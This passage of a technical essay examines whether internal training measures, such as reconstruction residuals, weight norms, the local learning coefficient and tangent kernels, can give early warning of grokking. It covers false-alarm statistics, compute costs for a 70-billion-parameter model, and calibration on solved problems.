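Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report both the alarms that came in time and those that went off in failed runs. Their signal rises when recent training no longer follows a simple pattern. It takes four steps to compute:

1. Choose 100 training examples and record the log-probability the network gives to each correct answer, every two steps.
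2. Summarize the 100 values by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.
3. Over a window of 500 steps, fit a linear rule that predicts the next readings from a short run of previous ones.
4. Reconstruct the whole window from its beginning with a simplified version of that rule, and measure the error.

With $\xi_t$ for the actual readings and $\hat\xi_t$ for the reconstructed ones, the reconstruction residual is

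$$\text{Res} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t \lVert \xi_t - \hat\xi_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \xi_t\rVert^2}}$$

A series of single readings such as 8, 4, 2, 1 has a residual of zero because halving each value gives the next. For 8, 4, 2, 4, the best rule of this kind multiplies each value by 0.57. Starting from 8, this rule ends at 1.5 instead of 4, which leaves a residual of 0.26.

Wang and colleagues tested the alarm on 17 runs with new random seeds, training transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps. Five runs grokked and 12 did not. The researchers defined onset as the first step at which held-out accuracy passed 99%. Their chosen rule triggered the alarm when the residual exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows, and they compared it with a looser and a stricter rule.

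| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught before onset | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

In the table, a low threshold gives longer warning but triggers an alarm in almost every run. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more of the networks that will grok. Even the strictest rule gave false alarms in a quarter of the failed runs. The figures are also imprecise. For the chosen rule, the 95% intervals are 28% to 99.5% for the share of grokking runs detected and 21% to 79% for the false alarm rate.

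Wang and colleagues also report a score of 0.93 for how well the residual ranks grokking runs above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Any single way of scoring the runs that produced the table's three results could reach at most 0.80, so the 0.93 must measure something other than whether an alarm comes in time. On a different set of 22 runs, ranking by the highest residual alone scored 0.41, while ranking by the weight norm scored 0.98. The norm probably did well because the runs differed in weight decay, which affects both the norm and the chance of grokking within 6,000 steps. With thresholds chosen for equal false alarm rates, the norm gave no alarms.

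Some alarms counted as false may have been correct. A run counted as a failure if it had not generalized by step 6,000, but Wang and colleagues note that some networks trained without weight decay generalize only after more than 500,000 steps. Howe calls runs that would generalize only after the cutoff "budget-censored" and distinguishes them from runs in which the ability can never form. Still, if generalization comes at step 500,000, an alarm at step 3,000 may be as unhelpful as a false one to someone paying for the computation.

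### A forecast tested in advance

Howe's experiments on small language models are the most careful test of an early warning so far. The warning was meant to predict when a model would develop induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage. If a text contains "Mr Okafor" and later another "Mr", a model with this ability predicts "Okafor". Earlier work had found that, before induction, transformers develop a component that attends to the previous token. Howe used the strength of this component as the warning signal.

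In 30 two-layer networks with identical settings, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975, and networks with earlier alarms nearly always acquired induction earlier. A well-chosen threshold on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when induction was already appearing.

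Howe turned the alarm into a forecast with a stated margin of error. Howe used half of the 30 runs to measure how far the actual time strayed from "alarm plus 975 steps", and set the margin to cover 90% of such cases. The resulting interval was about 300 steps wide and contained the actual time in all 15 of the other runs. Howe then finalized the rule and published it before training new networks. The interval contained the actual time in ten of ten runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in nine of ten with a new artificial language.

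A later experiment showed why this had worked. Halving the training step size made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, so a prediction based on a fixed interval would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way from the start of training to the event. A new rule, also fixed in advance, predicted that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number of the alarm. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 predicts an event between steps 5,550 and 6,800. Its predictions were correct in all five runs at a step size Howe had not used before.

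To measure false alarms, Howe built networks that could not learn induction, either by removing all repetition from their training text or by giving them only one layer. None of the 15 in the first experiment set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the preceding token is useful for reasons other than induction. In that language, the alarm went off in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Requiring an early improvement in copying repeated text at the same check removed all ten false alarms.

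That repair is a problem for detecting hidden learning because the second sign is a change in the model's outputs, so the combined alarm could never go off in a run whose answers stay the same. The first sign also requires knowing in advance which component precedes the ability. The evidence comes from one author studying one ability in small networks, and the only record that the rules came before the data is in Howe's own public repository.

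### The indicator that needed no answers

Howe's results on grokking itself, from 466 runs on modular arithmetic and MNIST, were less encouraging. Some of these runs included interventions that changed the time to grokking by up to a factor of 100. On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several measures warned of grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead, about 60% of the wait for grokking, and gave no false alarms on networks that were structurally unable to generalize. But when Howe built the forecaster on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, its warning time collapsed. The forecaster used the weight norm to suppress false alarms, and some interventions held the norm at a level where ordinary networks never generalized.

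On modular arithmetic, no forecaster could keep its false alarm rate to 5%. Some networks formed the structure of the general solution but could not use it, and they never generalized. These networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before generalizing, so a monitor that looks for a developing solution would raise a false alarm on them.

The indicator closest to what Gwern's loop requires used no labels. It measured the distribution of strengths across directions inside the network. In the first validation it looked like the best of the indicators, with a lead of 34,200 steps. Howe then registered a further test on new runs, and the indicator failed. It gave false alarms in networks that could not generalize, and it turned out to have been detecting mostly the intervention rather than the approach of grokking.

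### How many failures a test needs

An alarm that never misfires in a small test can still have a high false alarm rate. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of no false alarm in 12 failed runs is $(1-p)^{12}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

If an alarm produces no false alarms in 12 runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Xu's study of SCAN and Dyck had six control runs, so the limit would be 39% even if none had produced a false alarm. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 networks with the properly combined alarm, which lowers the limit to about 9%. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 failed runs with no false alarms. These limits apply only to failures like the ones tested, as Howe's artificial language demonstrates.

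False alarms are more likely in long runs because every reading is another chance for one. Normally distributed noise rises more than three standard deviations above its average about 0.13% of the time, so 100 independent readings during a plateau have about a 13% chance of producing at least one false alarm at that threshold. Requiring two high readings in a row greatly reduces this risk but gives somewhat less lead time. It doesn't prevent false alarms from a measure that drifts steadily upward in failed runs, as the wave score did.

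### What an alarm is worth when success is rare

The share of runs that would ever succeed matters as much as the quality of the alarm. Nobody knows that share for Gwern's loop, but suppose it is 1%. Suppose also that an alarm catches 80% of the runs that would succeed and misfires on 10% of the rest, which would be better than any rule in the test by Wang and colleagues. Out of 10,000 runs:

| | Would succeed | Would never succeed | Total |
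|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms are right, or about 7%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs would succeed, and the alarm catches a share $s$ of those and misfires on a share $f$ of the others, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the residual test, 29% of the runs grokked, and four of the ten alarms counted as early or false were right. If only 1% of runs would succeed, the same alarm, with its 50% false alarm rate, would be right 1.6% of the time, barely better than picking runs at random. For it to be right half the time at that success rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 370 failed runs without a false alarm.

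A 7% chance may still be worth acting on. Someone with many unsolved problems could train on each for a while and continue only where the alarm went off. In the example, they would abandon 89% of the runs and keep 80% of the eventual successes. For someone with a single run, continuing makes sense if a solution is worth at least 13 or 14 times the cost of the remaining training, provided the assumed rates are right.

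### Setting a threshold without an earlier success

Those rates come from runs with known outcomes, but on a problem that no run has solved, every known outcome is a failure. Xu, and also Wang and colleagues, instead compare each run with its own beginning, using a threshold of ten times the baseline. This requires no earlier run, but the threshold still has to be chosen, and Wang and colleagues chose theirs as a rule of thumb. When they applied it to a second group of 16 runs of the same task, with seeds they had used before, it gave no false alarms in the 11 runs that failed but missed all five that grokked. A threshold that can stop working when only the random seeds change is hard to trust on a new problem.

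Another option is to set the threshold on solved problems and apply it to unsolved ones. Howe tested such transfer between modular arithmetic and MNIST, and fitted thresholds failed in both directions. Rules based on a known mechanism worked better, but an unsolved problem has no known mechanism on which to base a rule.

A theory could in principle supply the threshold. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives formulas for simplified models that determine whether a model generalizes early, groks or fails to reach a target accuracy, and how long the plateau lasts. These results depend on the strength of the signal in the data, the weight decay and the number of dimensions. In one example with a weak signal, even a small weight decay prevented grokking. When the signal was ten times stronger, the model grokked at every weight decay shown. Someone training on a conjecture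 can choose the weight decay but cannot measure how strongly the text of the problem points to its proof.

The most practical way to estimate the false-alarm rate may be to produce failures on purpose. Howe recommends doing this for any monitored ability, either by removing the training signal that the ability requires or by using a network that cannot develop it. For Gwern's loop, a developer could train copies of the model for just as long on scrambled versions of the problem, or on similar statements known to be false, and set the alarm threshold above every value measured in those runs. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 10% would take 29 such runs without a false alarm. These controls would not show how often the alarm detects a run that is going to succeed, and a threshold high enough to avoid an alarm in every failed run might also miss a successful one.

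## Whether the measures could work on a large model

Gwern's doubt about monitoring dynamic grokking rests on a short argument:

- A model's outputs on a problem may stay the same for many updates, even if it is learning.
- Every internal measure of grokking is specific to a problem or an architecture, noisy, too costly for a large model, or flawed in some other way.
- It is therefore unclear how anyone could tell, even in principle, whether a run on a specific problem is working.

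Kumar and Sankaranarayanan proved that a network can improve while its logits on the training data stay fixed, so outputs can fail to show learning. They will not always fail, however, since many outputs did change in the networks Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained from random weights.

Most of the argument depends on the statement about internal measures. That statement's reference to other flaws is too broad to test, because every measurement has some flaw, but the evidence is relevant to the four complaints Gwern names.

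His conclusion also conflates the claim that no existing measure works yet with the claim that no measure could ever work. A survey of existing measures can support only the first claim, because researchers might still find a better measure.

### Requirements across all the measures

The table lists what each measure requires. "Training only" means the answers in the training data are enough. In the loop, those answers are the next tokens of the problem's text.

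| Measure | Known solution | Correct answers | Inputs | Type of network | Earlier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Yes | Yes | All possible inputs | Any, once someone has analyzed it | A finished run |
| Component that precedes induction | Yes | No | Some text | Transformer | To set the threshold |
| ILDR, linear probe, alignment, critical dimension | No | Yes | Many | Any | To set the threshold |
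| O-information | No | No | Many | Any | To set the threshold |
| Local complexity | No | No | One or more | Linear in patches | To set the threshold |
| Pathway distance | No | No | Many related texts | Mixture of experts | To set the threshold |
| Pathway consistency | No | No | One or more | Mixture of experts | To set the threshold |
| Weight norm, effective rank | No | No | None | Any | To set the threshold |
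| Alpha | No | No | None | Any | None, if its fixed scale holds |
| Local learning coefficient | No | Training only | Training data | Any | To set the threshold |
| Commutator defect, reconstruction residual | No | Training only | Training data | Any | To choose a multiple of the baseline |

Someone running the loop on an ordinary transformer could compute the measures in the last four rows, because these require no solution to the problem, no held-out examples and no special architecture. The complaint that the calculations are "problem-specific" is therefore wrong for much of the list.

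These measures are easier to calculate for a new model than to interpret. The weight norm at generalization varied from task to task, and effective rank fell at different times in different kinds of network, so researchers need earlier, similar runs to know which values indicate learning. Alpha's fixed scale is meant to remove that need, but the readings from gpt-oss-120b cast doubt on the scale.

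A measure can be noisy in two ways. Its readings may vary at random, as the local learning coefficient does from one sampler to the next. Averaging reduces this error, and eight independent samplers cut it by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. A measure may also respond to something other than learning. The commutator defect can rise because the gradients have shrunk, and effective rank fell early in training even in networks that never grokked. Averaging does not remove this kind of error, because every reading contains it. Most of the false alarms in the grokking experiments seem to be of this second kind.

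### Measures that stayed flat for most of the wait

Even a measure built from the correct solution may give almost no warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested this on a task they call parity matching. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and classifies whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). It was trained on 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs.

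If the logits for all the pairs are arranged in a table with 48 rows and 48 columns, the correct rule looks like a checkerboard. Lin and Wang measured how much of this pattern the logits contained. With $C_{ij}$ for the logit on the pair $(i, j)$ minus the average logit, the amount is

$$a = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} R_{ij} \qquad\text{with}\qquad R_{ij} = \frac{(-1)^{i+j}}{48}$$

If a network's centered logits are +3 for every matching pair and −3 for every other pair, then $a = 144$ and $aR$ reproduces those logits exactly. Restricted loss on this task is the held-out loss of a network that keeps only the average logit and $aR$.

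In four runs, restricted loss stayed near the level of guessing for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 steps before the ordinary held-out loss did. Lin and Wang also tried two measures modeled on the sparse parity work of Barak and colleagues. The distance of the weights from their starting values leveled off early in training. The strength of the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until the network was about to generalize.

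This result is a serious problem for progress measures, because the researchers knew the exact solution and still got almost no warning. Something useful may still have been forming earlier. A network could first learn to tell whether each number is odd or even, and only later combine the two. Lin and Wang report only the strength of the combined pattern, which would miss that first stage.

Their own method did detect a change during the plateau. They saved the full state of training at many points, and from each one they started ten copies of the run. For 500 steps, each copy trained with slightly more or less weight decay than usual, by at most 5%. Then the weight decay returned to normal and the copy trained on until it generalized. For a change of $\Delta\lambda$ starting at step $t_0$, the measured effect is

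$$\Delta T = T(t_0, \Delta\lambda) - T^0$$

where $T$ is the step at which the copy reached a chosen held-out accuracy and $T^0$ is the step at which the original run did.

When a copy's weight decay was changed early in the plateau, the size of the change had no stable relation to its effect. In the example run, this shifted around step 5,000 to 5,500. After that, larger increases in weight decay made a copy generalize sooner, and larger decreases made it generalize later. Held-out accuracy was still at the level of guessing, and the original run did not reach 95% until step 9,625. The weight norm did not reveal this shift, as it stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau. Lin and Wang found the same broad pattern in sparse parity and modular addition, across 70 runs and 239,260 copies.

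The reported lead for this ordered response is roughly 4,000 steps before the model reaches 90% accuracy. For restricted loss, it is 50 steps before held-out loss first falls. The runs were included only if they went from 55% to 75% accuracy in under 1,000 steps, so the different endpoints probably explain only part of the gap.

The ordered response still can't serve as an alarm, because measuring it requires training the copies until they generalize, and by then the original run would have generalized too. It can't be measured in a run that never generalizes. Lin and Wang screened 1,000 parity-matching runs and chose the 30 for their main analysis from the 177 that finished with at least 95% held-out accuracy. The other 823 would have been natural controls for a method that could distinguish runs that are learning from runs that are stuck.

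A variant might avoid the need for held-out answers because it uses only the weights. In three runs, Lin and Wang tracked the direction in which the weights moved after each temporary change. Copies changed early in the plateau visibly diverged from the original, while copies changed 500 steps later, when the ordered response first appeared, stayed close to it for several thousand steps. However, a network that had permanently settled into memorization might also return to its path after a small change, and the comparison included no such network.

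Lin and Wang limit their claims to small algorithmic tasks. They note that accuracy on harder tasks may rise in several stages, in which case there is no single time of generalization to measure. This could easily happen with a language model working on a proof.

### A measure that seemed to transfer

The empirical neural tangent kernel looked for a while like a measure that might work on any network. It describes how a training step on one input would change the output on another. For a network with a single output $f$, weights $\theta$ and two inputs $x$ and $x'$, it is

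$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A small step of size $\eta$ on $x'$ changes the output on $x$ by about $-\eta g K(x, x')$, where $g$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on $x'$. The one-neuron network from earlier, which computes $abx$, has the kernel

$$K(x, x') = (a^2 + b^2)\,x x'$$

For an input of 1, this is the sum that determined how fast that network learned, so the kernel can distinguish networks with identical outputs.

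With many inputs, the kernel becomes a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the inputs, and training changes the ones with the largest eigenvalues fastest. *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* reports that in a small network trained on modular arithmetic, these leading patterns match the features the network is known to use. The post also reports that changes in the eigenvalues can track the grokking transition.

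*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* extends the match to a one-layer transformer, where the kernel's leading patterns correspond to the waves the model used in that run. Unlike restricted loss, the kernel can be computed without knowing the frequencies beforehand. Some of the leading patterns in Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters, also appeared interpretable.

In November 2026, the group behind this work announced that it was giving the kernel lower priority as a tool for finding features. Jennifer Lin's *Progress Report* (2026) describes two observations from modular arithmetic that the group had hoped would hold more widely. A gap opened between the largest eigenvalues and the rest after the network had learned its features, and the eigenvectors turned toward those features during learning. The group tried to explain both with mean-field theory, which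 describes a network by the distribution of its neurons instead of following each one.

A decision about priorities is weaker evidence against the kernel than a failed test would be, and the results on modular arithmetic still hold. But the kernel was a strong candidate for a measure that needs no known solution, and its own proponents have not made it into a general tool. Even on arithmetic, the gap Lin describes appeared after the features had formed, so it would be more useful for confirming learning than for detecting it early. The eigenvectors might turn early enough to help, but an observer who does not know the features has nothing to compare the eigenvectors with.

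### What the measures cost at 70 billion parameters

Suppose the loop runs on a 70-billion-parameter dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, one checkpoint takes up 140 GB. Saving one every 100 updates over a 3,000-update run takes 4.2 TB, which fits on a single large hard drive, so storage is a minor cost.

For the arithmetic, a useful unit is one training step on 4,096 tokens. A step takes about six operations per weight per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradient:

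$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{15}$$

Here, one training step takes about 25,000 operations per weight. Finding the singular values of a square matrix with $n$ rows by a standard method takes about $\frac{8}{3}n^3$ operations, or $\frac{8}{3}n$ per weight. Many matrices in a model of this size have 8,192 rows or columns, which gives about 22,000 operations per weight. Computing the singular values of every weight matrix therefore takes about as much arithmetic as one training step. It may take longer, because graphics chips handle this calculation less efficiently than ordinary training.

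The next table gives the cost of a single reading in training steps, and the effect of taking a reading every 100 updates.

| Measure | Cost of one reading, in training steps | Gradient computation for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.0001 | Practically unchanged |
| Effective rank or alpha | About 1 | About 1% more |
| Commutator defect, five pairs of batches | 20 | 20% more |
| Local learning coefficient, 4,000 sampling steps | 4,000 | 41 times as much |
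| Response to weight decay, ten copies | About 41,000 | About 410 times as much |
| Exact tangent kernel on 500 tokens | Up to about 70 million | Up to about 700,000 times as much |

The figure for the local learning coefficient comes from spreading 4,000 gradient calculations over 100 updates, which adds 40 calculations to each update. With eight samplers per reading, as in the study of small transformers described earlier, the factor would be 321. The figure for the response to weight decay assumes that each copy needs another 4,100 steps to generalize, as in Lin and Wang's example run. Mapping the whole plateau of that run took 3,310 copies. If they generalized at about the same time as the original, they required around 17 million steps in total, about 1,800 times as many as the original run.

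The exact kernel is impractical to compute because its size depends on the number of possible outputs. As Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023) explain in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, a network with $O$ outputs has a kernel of size $NO \times NO$ on $N$ inputs. Using it takes memory proportional to $(NO)^2$ and up to $(NO)^3$ operations. For 500 tokens of text and a vocabulary of 100,000, $NO$ is 50 million, so the kernel would have $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries and fill 10 million GB at four bytes each. Approximations reduce it to $N \times N$, or 250,000 entries here, but each entry still compares two gradients of 70 billion numbers each. Storing 500 such gradients uncompressed at 16 bits per number would take 70 TB.

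A 41-fold increase in compute could still be affordable for someone with an important problem. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, 3,000 training steps take about 3.6 chip-hours and the 30 readings of the local learning coefficient take about 143. The table leaves out the attempt that the loop has to write after each update. Writing an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes nearly as much compute as a training step, so including attempts would reduce the factor from 41 to about 23.

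The text of a real problem may be shorter than 4,096 tokens. With 500 tokens, each gradient calculation takes about an eighth as much computation, but finding the singular values takes as much as before. Computing them every 100 updates would then add about 7% to the gradient computation instead of 1%, which is still practical.

The weight norm, effective rank, alpha and the commutator defect can scale to a large model, but the exact tangent kernel and any method that trains large numbers of copies to completion cannot. The local learning coefficient is practical to monitor in one run, but the 299 failed runs needed to show that an alarm's false alarm rate is below 1% would take about 44,000 chip-hours with this measure, compared with about 1,100 without it.

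### Whether detection is possible in principle

In principle, a measure could predict whether a run will find a solution within the next thousand updates, because the run's saved state and training procedure determine the outcome, apart from small differences in how hardware rounds numbers. Lin and Wang saved this state to start their copies from identical conditions. It included the weights, the optimizer's records, and the state of the random numbers and the data order.

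This does not settle whether a useful measure exists. The obvious way to extract the information is to run the thousand updates, and a measure is only worth having if it takes less compute than that.

An alarm that perfectly predicts success is too much to expect. A run on an open conjecture can end in a proof only if a proof exists, so an alarm that was never wrong would show that the conjecture is provable before anyone had proved it. This does not rule out an alarm that is right more often than chance. Such an alarm would be enough for someone deciding whether to pay for another thousand updates, provided it is accurate enough to be useful when few runs would succeed.

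Learning might also happen too abruptly for any early sign. *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network* (2026), a post on Nisch's homepage, explains a theory by Rubin and collaborators that connects grokking to a first-order transition. Freezing is the familiar example: water can stay liquid below its freezing point and then turn to ice all at once. In the theory, the weights of a hidden layer begin without any preferred direction. At the transition, some of them align with a single useful direction $u$, and the covariance of the weights, which describes how they spread in each direction, gains an extra term. In simplified form it becomes

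$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 I + s\,uu^\top$$

so the variance is $\sigma^2 + s$ along $u$ and $\sigma^2$ in every other direction.

An observer could find $u$ without knowing the solution by looking for the direction with unusually large variance. The theory thus offers a general sign that a feature has formed, but this sign may not give advance warning. If a real network stayed in its old state as supercooled water stays liquid, its weights might contain no trace of the new direction until the switch. However, the theory describes where a Bayesian network settles, not its path through training. In modular addition the general mechanism formed gradually, so an abrupt switch does not rule out advance warning in every case.

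Progress in interpreting neural networks could also weaken the objection that the measures are problem-specific. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives figures for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of them in 2023. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Someone with such tools could describe a model's neurons at step 0 and at step 3,000 and see what had changed, without choosing a measure in advance.

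Hindustan Times also reports doubts from Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind. He thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something in combination that their individual meanings do not reveal. A proof would seem to depend on such combinations. A mathematician also could not tell from a list of changed neurons which changes bring a proof closer, when nobody knows what the proof involves.

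In another experiment, reported by the Czech site Root.cz in *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, researchers at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the parameters of a network, and Astra identified which computer game the network had been trained to play. Astra also repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that kept repeating its reasoning and failing to finish its answers. Changing 0.016% of the weights raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. Root.cz notes that most of the gain came from removing a fault, not from new mathematical ability.

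Recognizing a game the model was trained on is easier than recognizing half of an unknown proof, but these results weaken the claim that weights are unreadable in principle. The repair changed about one weight in 6,000 and altered the model's performance sixfold, so how far the weights have moved may be a poor measure of how much a model can do.

In his essay, Gwern expects a large model that has fully grokked to be easier to interpret, because an algorithmic core will have replaced much of its memorized material. If so, the shift toward that core might be visible in the checkpoints. He proposes looking for such a shift in language models trained on arithmetic. But he is describing a model trained for a long time on varied text, and training on a single problem may not reorganize a model nearly as much.

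### Calibrating cheap measures on solved problems

The best answer to Gwern is to develop an alarm on problems that people have already solved, which does not require reading the solution out of the weights. Someone could run the loop on many such problems, record the measures that take little compute, and use a verifier to check which runs succeeded. They could then choose the alarm that best separated successes from failures in half of the runs, check it on the other half, and apply it to an unsolved problem of the same kind. The alarm would only have to work for this model, these training settings and similar problems.

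One would calibrate most instruments this way, and the compute required is manageable. If 1% of runs succeed, collecting 20 successes takes about 2,000 runs. At 3.6 chip-hours per run, the updates would take about 7,200 chip-hours, not counting the compute for writing the attempts. Adding the local learning coefficient would raise that figure to about 294,000. With 20 successes, the estimates would be rough. If the alarm caught 16 of them, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from 56% to 94%.

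The plan assumes that the loop sometimes succeeds, but nobody has published a run in which it did. It also assumes that the successes come from learning. A model that solves a problem once in 3,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of solving it during 3,000 attempts without any training. The calibration problems therefore have to be ones that a frozen copy of the model cannot solve in at least as many attempts. They should also have been solved only after the model's training data ended, since otherwise the loop might just be helping the model recall a published proof.

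The measure must also change while the attempts are still failing in the same way. If new approaches appear in the attempts as early as the measure changes, someone can read the attempts without examining the weights.

A testbed that Gwern proposed for a different purpose would suit a first trial. Language models can do most ordinary arithmetic but fail on rare hard cases. He would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and look for training methods that improve performance on them. The answers are known, new problems are easy to generate, and researchers can measure held-out accuracy throughout. The trial could show whether any measure that takes little compute gives useful warning in a pretrained language model. But arithmetic problems share one method, so learning on some of them can help with the rest, which may not be true of open conjectures.

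The most important assumption is that the measures behave similarly on unsolved and solved problems. Howe's fitted thresholds failed when moved between modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, though those tasks differ far more than two theorems in the same field. Unsolved problems also tend to be harder than solved ones, because people usually solve the easier problems first. A solution that requires a new idea might change the weights differently from one that combines familiar steps.

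Researchers could test part of this assumption by sorting the solved problems by difficulty, setting the threshold on the easier half and applying it to the harder half. If the alarm missed far more successes or gave far more false alarms on the harder half, researchers shouldn't trust it on even harder problems. Similar error rates on both halves would strengthen the case for using it, though an open conjecture might still be harder than any problem in the test.
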